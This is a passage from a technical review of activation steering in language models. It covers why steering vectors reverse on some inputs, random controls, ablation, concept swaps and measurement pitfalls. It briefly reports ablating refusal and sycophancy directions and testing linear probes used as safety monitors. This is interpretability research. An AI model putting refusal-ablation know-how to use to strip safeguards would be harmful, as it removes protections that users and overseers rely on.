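Applying the autoencoder to steered activations instead of the vector itself avoids much of this problem, because those activations are closer to its training data. In one example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards "service" raised the share of service-related features from 4.41% to 15.91%, although the text hardly changed. A single example is limited evidence, but it shows that a vector can affect features related to its concept even when the effect isn't visible in the output. For differences of means, Mayne and colleagues similarly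 suggest decomposing the activations from both groups before subtracting, so that features can have negative values.

A positive control would make the recovery test much easier to interpret. Researchers could build a vector from a known feature, add the kind of formatting differences that real vectors contain, and check whether the test recovers the feature. If the test misses it, a recovery rate near zero mostly reflects the test's limitations rather than the contents of the vectors. If the test recovers it, Shukla's result would be strong evidence that vectors which steer towards a concept usually don't contain the feature that the autoencoder assigns to that concept.

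## Why the same vector works on some inputs and not others

An average effect can hide inputs on which a vector does nothing, or does the opposite of what its label suggests. Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to examine this input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They made difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about a persona or a behaviour such as preferring immediate rewards, and steered chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, and measured how steeply this difference rose with steering strength.

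For some behaviours, the slopes clustered around one clearly positive value. For others, they formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

### How often steering runs backwards

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Joschka Braun extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. In the thesis, Braun tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 of these datasets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. The effect on a question is the logit difference with steering minus the difference without it, so a negative number means steering shifted the logits opposite to the intended direction.

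Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that responded best, steering added 2.1 to 3.2 logits on average but still had the opposite effect on roughly 10 to 23% of questions. In the six that responded worst, this happened on about half.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would respond well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that it averages, one from each training question. The other is separability, which measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

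d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Variation in the lengths of the differences did not distinguish good datasets from bad ones.

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. In the best datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the worst, more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst.

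This creates a confound, because the thesis's experiments normally added every vector at a strength of 1 without rescaling it. Datasets with low agreement were therefore also steered more weakly, which could explain part of their smaller average effect. It probably doesn't explain the reversals, since weaker steering usually shrinks an effect without changing its sign.

Making the differences agree more also seems unlikely to make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Those additions made the differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun attributes the unreliability to how the model represents the behaviour rather than to the training prompts, but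 notes that the evidence is correlational.

Steering success on individual questions was much less correlated across the seven vectors, and was negatively correlated for some pairs, which complicates that conclusion. If a question was hard to steer only because of how the model represents the behaviour, all seven vectors should have failed on it.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (earlier titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) found no relation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). This conflicts with the thesis less than it seems to, because they measured separation as the raw gap between positive and negative examples, which ignores the spread within each group. They also measured success by the trait score of the steered text, which depends partly on how much of the trait the model shows without steering.

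### What could make the effect vary

If every layer after the steered one were linear, adding a vector would change a given logit by the same amount on every input. The changes in probability would still differ because the starting probabilities differ, but they would all have the same sign. Different starting probabilities can't explain why a vector raises a logit difference on some inputs and lowers it on others.

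Steering would also fail on these multiple-choice questions if the network were linear, because the vector would shift the logits by the same amount on every question. A vector that always raised "A" over "B" by 1 logit would help where "A" shows the behaviour and hurt equally where "B" does. For the average effect to be positive, later layers must combine the vector with the question, so that it favours "A" on some questions and "B" on others. A good vector's effect on the logits must therefore vary somewhat between inputs.

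A steering vector can favour a particular answer label as well as the intended behaviour. Suppose a vector raises the answer that shows the behaviour by 1 logit relative to the other answer, but also raises "Yes" by 3 relative to "No". Its effect is +4 where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −2 where "No" does. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, the average effect is +1, even though half of them move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found such biases in many datasets, and the favoured label varied by dataset. The labels often explained much of the variation in the steering effect, but in other datasets most of it remained unexplained.

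The labels in the training data were balanced, which should have cancelled any preference for one label. But they cancel only if the label shifts the activations by equal and opposite amounts in the two halves of the data. If the differences are b + t in one half and b − 0.5t in the other, where b is the effect of the behaviour and t is the effect of the label, their average is b + 0.25t, so some of the label's effect remains.

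A concept may have no single direction. If it lies on a ring, as the days of the week might, one vector can move two inputs in opposite directions around it. Adding (0, 1) to the point (1, 0) turns it anticlockwise, but adding it to (−1, 0) turns that point clockwise. The thesis favours an explanation of this type and takes low agreement as a sign of it. However, low agreement can also occur when a concept is linear. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) might contain the same amount of the concept, along (1, 0), plus unrelated differences between the texts. Averaging them would then remove the unrelated part and leave (3, 0), a good vector for the concept.

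Even if a concept has only one direction, adding the same vector could work on some inputs and not others if it moves some activations into a new basin and leaves others in their original one.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* attributes the variation to overlap between concepts. It keeps the idea that each concept has a direction but drops the assumption that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular, which can't hold for all of them when there are more concepts than dimensions.

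Adding a request for the concept to a prompt changes the model's activation, and the direction of that change is the axis, the ideal push for that prompt. A steering vector averaged over many prompts is usually tilted away from this axis, so it also pushes sideways. According to the hypothesis, the effect of this sideways push depends on its direction in the normal plane, which is at right angles to the axis. In some ranges of directions, called sensitive sectors, the push mostly adds the target concept, while in others it mostly adds competing concepts. The same vector can therefore push into a sensitive sector for one prompt and outside it for another.

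To look for sectors, the researchers used gradient descent to find vectors of 20 different lengths that made the model write a target text for one prompt. They used the main direction among these vectors as the axis and the next two to define the plane, then tried 30 directions around the plane. They found favourable and unfavourable regions that stayed in roughly the same place along the axis, although in one example a strong enough push produced the concept in every direction. Almost any smooth network would show something similar, because a small sideways push that helps in one direction will usually hurt in the opposite one.

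A broader experiment covered 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the text coherent for longer. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but so does a simpler explanation. Shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, which weakens all of its effects.

The paper's strongest claim is that nobody can reliably predict the result for a single prompt from the prompt's axis and the steering vector. Suppose three concepts lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An axis of (1, 1) could then consist of one unit of each of the first two concepts or one unit of the third, and these mixtures can have different sensitive sectors. Consistent with this, prompts with similar axes did not start to show a concept at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

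But the proof leaves out the starting activation. The paper assumes that each point in its idealised space corresponds to one output, so anyone who knows the starting point and the steering vector can add them to find the output. The theorem shows only that the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to predict a single outcome. The near-zero correlation is also weak evidence for sectors, since prompts with similar axes could respond differently for other reasons, such as how likely the concept was before steering.

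Each explanation makes a prediction that researchers could test:

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal starting probabilities | Effects become equal in log-odds | They stay unequal, and many have the wrong sign |
| Answer labels in the vector | Swapping the two options of a question reverses the effect | Average effects differ by label |
| No single direction | A push that depends on the activation succeeds where fixed vectors fail | Low agreement, which has other possible causes |
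| Overlapping concepts | Turning the sideways push to another hour, at constant length, changes the outcome as predicted beforehand | Sectors found only by trying every hour |

The explanations can be true at the same time, and a preference for "Yes" is an example of one concept overlapping with another. Swapping the answer options would be the easiest test, because it needs no new vectors and doesn't change the content of the question.

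### Moving a vector to a new format

Vectors often keep working when the prompt changes, but less reliably. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system message, which tells a chatbot how to behave in general. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to remain so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, so vectors may transfer less well when used to steer a model towards something it rarely does.

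Opielka and colleagues studied larger changes of format. They presented each of seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, as English questions, questions in another language and multiple choice. To make function vectors, they scrambled the examples in a prompt and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average from intact prompts. They kept the heads for which this did most to restore the right answer. For a second type of vector, they kept the heads whose outputs were most alike for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. They call these "concept vectors", but function vectors are also concept vectors in the usual broad sense, so "invariant vectors" is a clearer name.

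In all four models, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for invariant vectors did not overlap. The steering results also differed. One prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to the antonym, "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when an antonym vector was added.

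| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French questions | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The other relations mostly showed the same trade-off between strength in the original format and consistency across formats.

The function vector from French questions still carried the antonym concept. The model's output, "Su", is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", so the model gave an antonym in the wrong language. This counts as a failure only because the score was based on the English word. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly reproduced their format, in which answers begin with a bracket.

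A strong causal effect is poor evidence that a vector represents an abstract concept. The function vector changes the answer, but it adds something closer to "give an antonym in this format" than to "antonym". Consistency across formats is also poor evidence that the model relies on a vector. Invariant vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and even patching from one format to another didn't select their heads. Opielka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads may detect the relation while the function heads apply it, or that the invariant heads are only a backup.

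The weak effect without examples may partly reflect saturation near zero, because they recorded changes in probability and not in log-odds.

### Side effects and kinds of behaviour

Whether steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the results from 0 to 100. They compared steering with telling the same model which role to play.

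| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They propose that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Adding a "Marie Curie" vector may change the tone without bringing in facts about her life, whereas a prompt with her name can lead the model to retrieve them. This is plausible, but the ranking isn't stable. When they varied the steering strength, familiar types and formatting habits peaked highest, and personality traits peaked lower. They also steered at only one layer, which may have suited some behaviours better than others.

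Steering had severe side effects. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 compared with about 88. This damage can distort the trait scores. Hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and Bas and Novak interpret this as a sign that the model has a distinct and easily amplified representation of hallucination. But a model whose answers have become irrelevant and incoherent will also make false statements. Their interpretation needs evidence that the hallucination vector produces more false statements than other vectors that reduce coherence equally.

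Vectors made from more training examples allowed stronger steering before the text broke down, at least for the plotted "vegan" persona. This may be because a vector made from few examples contains more accidental features of those texts, which steering amplifies along with the concept.

### Adjusting the strength for each token

One way to limit side effects is to steer only where the text calls for it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a probe at each steered layer to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. The probe's output then scales the push for every token. For a vector that is added to the activations, this amounts to

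h ← h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

If the probe gives a token a 0.9 probability of being unwanted, the token receives 90% of the steering vector v. At a probability of 0.02, it receives almost none. The probe's direction w can differ from v, so the method can use separate directions to detect unwanted tokens and to change the output.

A test of the method on toxic text used 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the probes. The strength for each method was chosen to reduce toxicity most while limiting damage to predictions of Wikipedia text and scores on a general-knowledge test. In Qwen 2.5 7B, difference-of-means steering lowered the toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the probe lowered it to 9.8%. Two smaller models also improved.

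In a demonstration with bananas in place of toxic content, the probe kept steering from disrupting an unrelated story but did not always keep the output coherent when the prompt involved bananas. Ordinary steering away from bananas turned a story about an old man and his sons into a passage about computer code. With the probe, the story continued normally, even at twice the overall steering strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the fruit disappeared, but the difference-of-means version continued with nonsense about numbered text files.

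The probe can help when only some tokens need steering. If the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on an input, the probe can weaken that effect but not reverse it, because g(h) always lies between 0 and 1.

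## Experiments that test more than steering alone

When steering changes the output, the cause may be the concept, general damage to the model, or something else in the vector, such as a preference for "Yes". Further measurements can help distinguish these causes, although each has its own limitations.

### Curves over many strengths

The simplest extension is to steer at several positive and negative strengths, measure the log-odds at each, and fit a slope near zero strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses each strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, so that models can be compared. For a vector meant to favour Paris over Tokyo, it requires that adding the vector raises the log-odds of Paris-related tokens over Tokyo-related ones, that adding the Tokyo vector lowers them, and that random vectors do neither.

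Using both signs helps separate the effect of a direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all. If E(α) is the change in log-odds at strength α, then

directional part = [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2

shared part = [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2

In Qwen3 14B, the anti-sycophancy vector of Luo and colleagues changed the logit difference by +4.23, and its negative changed it by −3.90. The directional part is therefore 4.07 and the shared part only 0.17. Random directions raised the same measure by 1.12 on average. Because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely, their directional parts should cancel in the average, so the 1.12 must come from the shared part. Disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction therefore tended to make it look less sycophantic.

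A curve is only informative up to the steering strength at which the model deteriorates. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested strengths from −2 to 2 for seven behaviours in four models, and accepted only those that lowered scores on three standard benchmarks by at most a set number of percentage points. With a limit of one point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign had no usable strength, compared with only one combination when the limit was three points. But the strengths accepted under the three-point limit also lowered scores by 10 points on average on a mathematics test not used in the selection. That test had only 64 questions, and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. Still, checking a few benchmarks doesn't show that steering leaves everything else intact.

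### Random controls

Luo and colleagues match random controls to the concept vector by how much they disturb the model, not by length. For a vector v at a small strength c, they approximate the disturbance κ as

κ ≈ ½c² (v · Fv)

Here κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. The matrix F describes how sensitive those probabilities are to a push in each direction. If v · Fv is 1 for one vector and 4 for another of the same length, the second needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance. When κ is held fixed, the effect on a behaviour score s is about

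√(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(v · Fv)

so what remains is how well the vector lines up with the behaviour, relative to its general disruptiveness.

A stricter control also matches the covariance of natural activations. It can be built by multiplying a vector z of independent random numbers by the square root of the covariance matrix Σ and rescaling. This concentrates the control in directions along which activations vary, which later layers are more likely to use. Luo and colleagues used a cruder version, drawing random directions from the space spanned by the eight main directions of variation. They compared these controls with uniformly random directions and with vectors built from the real pairs of examples with random signs. All controls had the same κ, and the real vector's effect was 4.23.

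| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Real pairs, random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The stricter controls come closer to matching the real vector's effect partly because they contain some of that vector. If every pair of examples differed in exactly the same way, flipping the signs of the differences at random and rescaling would always give either the real vector or its negative. Good contrast data therefore make it harder for the real vector to outperform this control. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the control's component along the real vector and the rest of it shrink at the same rate. Researchers should report the cosines between the controls and the real vector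 along with the comparison.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. The usual p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls at least as strong) / (1 + number of controls)

With 100 control draws, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. Luo and colleagues required p below 0.01 after correcting for three kinds of control, a threshold that 100 draws of each kind could not meet. With 320 draws of each kind, the smallest possible corrected value is 3/321, or about 0.0093.

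Average effects of random controls can also mislead. Raj found averages near zero for three kinds of control, including vectors with random signs, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. But controls with random signs push towards the behaviour about as often as away from it, so their average would be near zero even if many of them had large effects. The spread of the controls' effects is more informative. A nonzero average is also informative. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English under random vectors.

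### Ablation

Ablation removes the part of the activations along v. It can have little effect even when the model uses v, because another copy of the same information can compensate. The result also depends on which direction researchers remove, even among directions that all detect the concept well.

The earlier example with joy s and informality n shows why. The activation is (s + n, n). Suppose the network outputs the first entry minus the second, which equals s. Removing the probe direction (1, −1) leaves s/2 + n in both entries, so the output is always zero, although a new probe could still partly detect joy. If we instead remove the difference-of-means direction (1.5, 0.5), which also contains some informality, the output becomes 0.4s − 0.8n, so 40% of the joy signal remains, mixed with informality.

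A 2026 forum post proposes adding ablation to the standard checks on linear probes, some of which serve as safety monitors. The post compares difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Steering worked in every case, with larger effects at larger strengths, but ablation often failed. In Gemma 2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. In Llama 3, removing the difference-of-means direction for sycophancy reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction did not.

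The proposed check first computes the difference of means twice, once as usual and once after removing the direction of greatest variation within the groups. If the two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.80, the researcher keeps the ordinary one. Otherwise, the researcher uses the second, assuming that something like formality or text length has contaminated the first. The researcher then ablates the chosen direction at every token. If the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero on the expected side, the direction counts as a causal handle. If not, the check raises an alarm. In Gemma 2, the second vector lowered refusals by 17 points. Across 22 cases, the check recovered 17 causal handles and raised five alarms.

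Ablation is a useful addition, but those figures are weaker than they look. The author chose the 0.80 threshold on the same 22 cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted them the same way. The post also doesn't test independently of ablation which directions were causal handles. As the author acknowledges, an alarm could mean that later layers restored the missing signal. A successful ablation could also reflect damage to the network, so it needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions.

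### Swapping values between matched inputs

A gentler intervention gives the activation along v the value it has on another input. If h comes from one text and h′ from a matched text, and v has length one, the swap is

h ← h + ((h′ − h) · v)v

The model does produce the new value, though perhaps not in combination with the rest of h. The work on subspace illusions showed that a swap can still act through a normally inactive part of the network.

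In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Fabien used swaps to look for a gender direction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. One pair of inputs was "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If one direction carries gender and nothing else differs, swapping along it should make the model continue the first sentence as it would the second. Fabien used gradient descent to find the direction that worked best. The direction was trained on simple English sentences about "she" and "he", but it also worked on harder sentences and in French, where directions from ordinary probes failed.

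The test needs pairs that differ only in the concept, which are easy to write for gender but hard for something like honesty. It also doesn't penalise a direction for carrying information beyond the concept. In the extreme case, swapping the entire activation would always succeed, so Fabien also checked the effects on unrelated concepts such as politics. Fabien became less enthusiastic after later experiments, in which the method worked much worse on web text where names and pronouns had been exchanged automatically, and ablating the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

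Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction, but it can also learn several at once. For k directions, it learns a matrix R with k perpendicular columns of length one and applies

h ← h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

Searching for a k-dimensional subspace to swap can find a concept that no single direction captures, and comparing different values of k suggests how many dimensions the concept occupies. But a larger k gives the search more freedom to find a path the network doesn't normally use, and when k equals the full dimension of the activation, the swap replaces the whole activation. Success is therefore stronger evidence if k is small and the test pairs weren't used in the search.

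### Concept swaps with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swap concepts within a single activation. They use lens vectors, the writing vectors that the Jacobian lens gives for each token. To replace a source concept with a target, they put the two vectors into a matrix V and compute

c = V†h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

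The pseudoinverse V† computes how much of each vector the activation contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. For example, if the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 1, 7) becomes (1, 4, 7).

One experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" at every token changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the answer that matched the new concept ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

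This is better evidence that the model uses the concept than making it say "ant", which is the effect the lens vector was chosen for. Here, later layers had to use "ant" to look up a different answer. Another possible explanation is that the "ant" vector already contains some of the vector for "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model computes that concept before the answer.

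They also tested how much depends on the lens vectors in particular by building an ordinary difference-of-means vector for each intermediate concept and splitting it into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance.

| What they swapped | Naming an item the model had thought of | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
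| Lens part of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens amounts held at original values | 0% | 6% |

A naming trial succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and a question trial succeeded if the new answer came first. The naming test used up to 16 lens vectors. Most of a concept vector can thus have little to do with the behaviour it is meant to explain. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the lens part in later layers. This is plausible, but holding the lens amounts fixed also preserves the original concept, which by itself would favour the original answer.

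The swaps are less reliable when reused across different kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language and continent. In tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. Countries worked best and number words worst, and failures were more common where the lens had detected little of the original concept. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, which offers the method for open models, warns that it is easy to intervene too strongly on smaller models and recommends swapping at fewer layers.

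Whether a swap works also depends on the task. On a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Sonnet 4.5 say the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Results were similar across eight passages. A researcher who had tested only the continuations would have concluded that the model doesn't use the "Spanish" vector.

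Ablation gave a similar contrast. Removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token across enough layers, except those for words the model was about to write, reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to near zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

### Several tests of one direction

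In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied steering, alignment search and erasure to a direction for factual correctness. They trained probes on model activations at the end of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across 11 models, the probes had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5.

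| Test | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, Qwen2 7B | Errors in the model's answers | 61% at −5, 52% at +5 |
| Alignment search, five models | A classifier's AUC | Highest with 1 to 5 dimensions |
| Erasure with RLACE, five models | A classifier's AUC | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Erasure with INLP, five models | A classifier's AUC | 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds |

The steering result is the only one about the model's behaviour. The error rate fell steadily as the steering strength increased, by 9.1 points in total. At full strength, the added vector was about a quarter as long as a typical activation. Adding a random direction instead raised the error rate by 0.8 points. A second control, the part of a random direction perpendicular to the probe, changed it by 0.3 points. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the probe anyway, so the second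 control adds little to the first.

With so few controls per model, it is hard to tell how large a chance effect could be. The learned direction reduced errors by 2.8 to 10.0 points in all six models that Cho and colleagues steered. In Gemma 2 2B, however, it reduced errors by 2.8 points while the perpendicular control increased them by 4.5. The paper reports the 7.3-point difference as a specific effect, although the control had the larger effect. The evidence is much stronger for the two Qwen2 models, where the direction changed the error rate by 9.1 points and the controls changed it by at most 1.0. The error measure was also crude, since it counted the words an answer shared with the known correct and incorrect answers.

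Cho and colleagues regard alignment search as their only test that limits how many dimensions the mechanism occupies, and they put the limit at five. But they ran it on stored activations and trained it to flip a classifier's prediction, without running the rest of the language model, so it provides little evidence about which dimensions the model itself uses. The classifier's AUC also hardly depended on the number of dimensions. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32.

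Both erasure tests also measured only what a classifier could still detect. RLACE looks for a projection that leaves linear classifiers unable to recover the concept, and it brought the AUC down to chance. INLP repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction, yet after 32 rounds the AUC was still 0.75 in Qwen2 7B. These results can both be correct, because a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel other signals. Removing the classifier's direction can therefore leave much of the concept behind, as removing (1, −1) did in the two-number example. But chance-level detection after RLACE shows only that the probe needed what was removed. To test whether the model needs it too, Cho and colleagues would have to erase the direction while the model answers questions.

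The label "correctness" may also be too broad. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, although probes trained on those sets worked well on them. A direction that helps a model avoid common misconceptions could have little to do with whether it gets a science question right.

### Measuring the output in another way

A vector can look specific in one answer format but not in another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared multiple-choice vectors with random vectors of the same length under several ways of encoding the answer. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original labels, 5.49 with direct answers and 4.71 with opaque labels, but zero with reversed labels. A vector that favours both a concept and a particular letter could produce this pattern, because the two effects oppose each other when the labels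 are reversed.

Raj had a language model grade free text from 0 to 4 without telling it which texts were steered. Each vector had already worked on multiple-choice questions.

| Behaviour | Subtracting the vector | No steering | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased equally with positive and negative steering, which suggests that steering itself disturbed the model and made it less accurate.

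Luo and colleagues tested whether their anti-sycophancy vector made models more truthful or just more inclined to disagree. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models and scored fixed answers in two ways. Steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right, so the models were partly just opposing the user. The exception was Qwen3 14B with one of the scoring methods.

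Three people then rated free text from the same models, and the result was the opposite. Steering raised the share of responses with the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite when the user was wrong, and did not lower it when the user was right. In Qwen it raised the share by less than 2 points. An automatic judge scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement with the human raters, below the 0.80 the researchers had required, so its ratings could not settle the matter.

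### A constructed experiment

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, a researcher has a difference-of-means vector v for joy, rescaled to length one. In new texts, the activation's component along v averages 4 for joyful texts, −4 for miserable ones and 0 for neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group. The sign of this component alone correctly classifies about 95% of the joyful and miserable texts, which is evidence of decodability.

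The researcher then steers on neutral prompts and measures the log-odds of a joyful ending over a matched miserable one.

| α | −16 | −8 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.2 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The log-odds are nearly linear in steering strength between −4 and 4 and flatten outside that range. The component also naturally varies over roughly this range, so the researcher uses only the five strengths in it. The best-fitting slope is 0.50 logits per unit of strength.

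The next test steers with 100 random unit vectors that have the covariance of natural activations, at the same five strengths. Their slopes average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the largest absolute slope is 0.17. None reaches 0.50, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This result supports control but not yet use, because part of v might act through a path that is inactive on ordinary text.

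For the ablation, the researcher takes joyful prompts with average log-odds of 3.0 and sets their component along v to 0, the neutral average. Moving the component from 4 to 0 at a slope of 0.50 should lower the log-odds by 2.0. They fall by 1.8, to 1.2, while ablating random directions changes them by less than 0.1. The joyful ending still has a probability of 0.77, so v contributes to the preference but isn't strictly necessary for it. If the log-odds had stayed at 3.0, the researcher couldn't have ruled out that the model uses v, because a second copy of the signal could have kept them there.

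The swap uses pairs such as "She opened the letter and smiled" and "She opened the letter and sobbed", with average log-odds of 3.0 and −3.0. Giving the joyful prompts the component from their miserable partners moves it from 4 to −4. Steering had an effect of 0.50 per unit, so the log-odds should fall by 4.0. They fall by 3.8, or 0.48 per unit, and ablation gives 0.45. This agreement is good evidence that the model uses the component, because the ablation and swap estimates depend on differences that occur in ordinary text. A path that was inactive on such text and responded only to steering would not have produced those estimates.

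Swapping the entire activation lowers the log-odds by 6.0. The direction v therefore accounts for about 63% of the difference between the prompts. The rest must depend on other directions, so uniqueness does not hold.

Three further tests seem to show no effect. Two use the joy vector on prompts that are already joyful, and one uses a weekday vector on the neutral prompts.

| Test | Probability at α = 0 | Probability at α = 4 | Log-odds at α = −4, 0 and 4 |
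|---|---|---|---|
| Joy vector, very joyful prompts | 0.993 | 0.999 | 3.0, 5.0, 7.0 |
| Joy vector, ecstatic prompts | 0.998 | 0.998 | 4.3, 6.2, 6.3 |
| Weekday vector, neutral prompts | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.1 |

The weekday vector has the largest effect of the three when measured by probability. Measured by log-odds, the joy vector works as well on the very joyful prompts as on neutral ones, so only the probability was saturated. On the ecstatic prompts, adding the vector hardly raises the probability or the log-odds, but subtracting it lowers the log-odds by 1.9, so something inside the network is limiting the effect in one direction. If neither adding nor subtracting the vector had worked there, the researcher would have had to try less extreme prompts, or stronger pushes in case the activations were on a plateau.

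With the weekday vector, the probability starts at 0.50, far from either limit, and the slope of 0.025 is well within the range for random vectors. Before concluding that the vector has no effect, the researcher should check how large an effect the test could have detected. Luo and colleagues recommend testing vectors whose alignment with a known effective direction is set in advance. Here, a vector with a cosine of 0.4 to v and no other effect should have a slope of 0.20, just above the steepest random slope of 0.17. At a cosine of 0.3, the slope would be 0.15, which is within the random range and so would not be detected. The null result therefore rules out slopes of about 0.2 or more for these endings, but the weekday vector could still determine how the model answers a question about what day comes after Monday.
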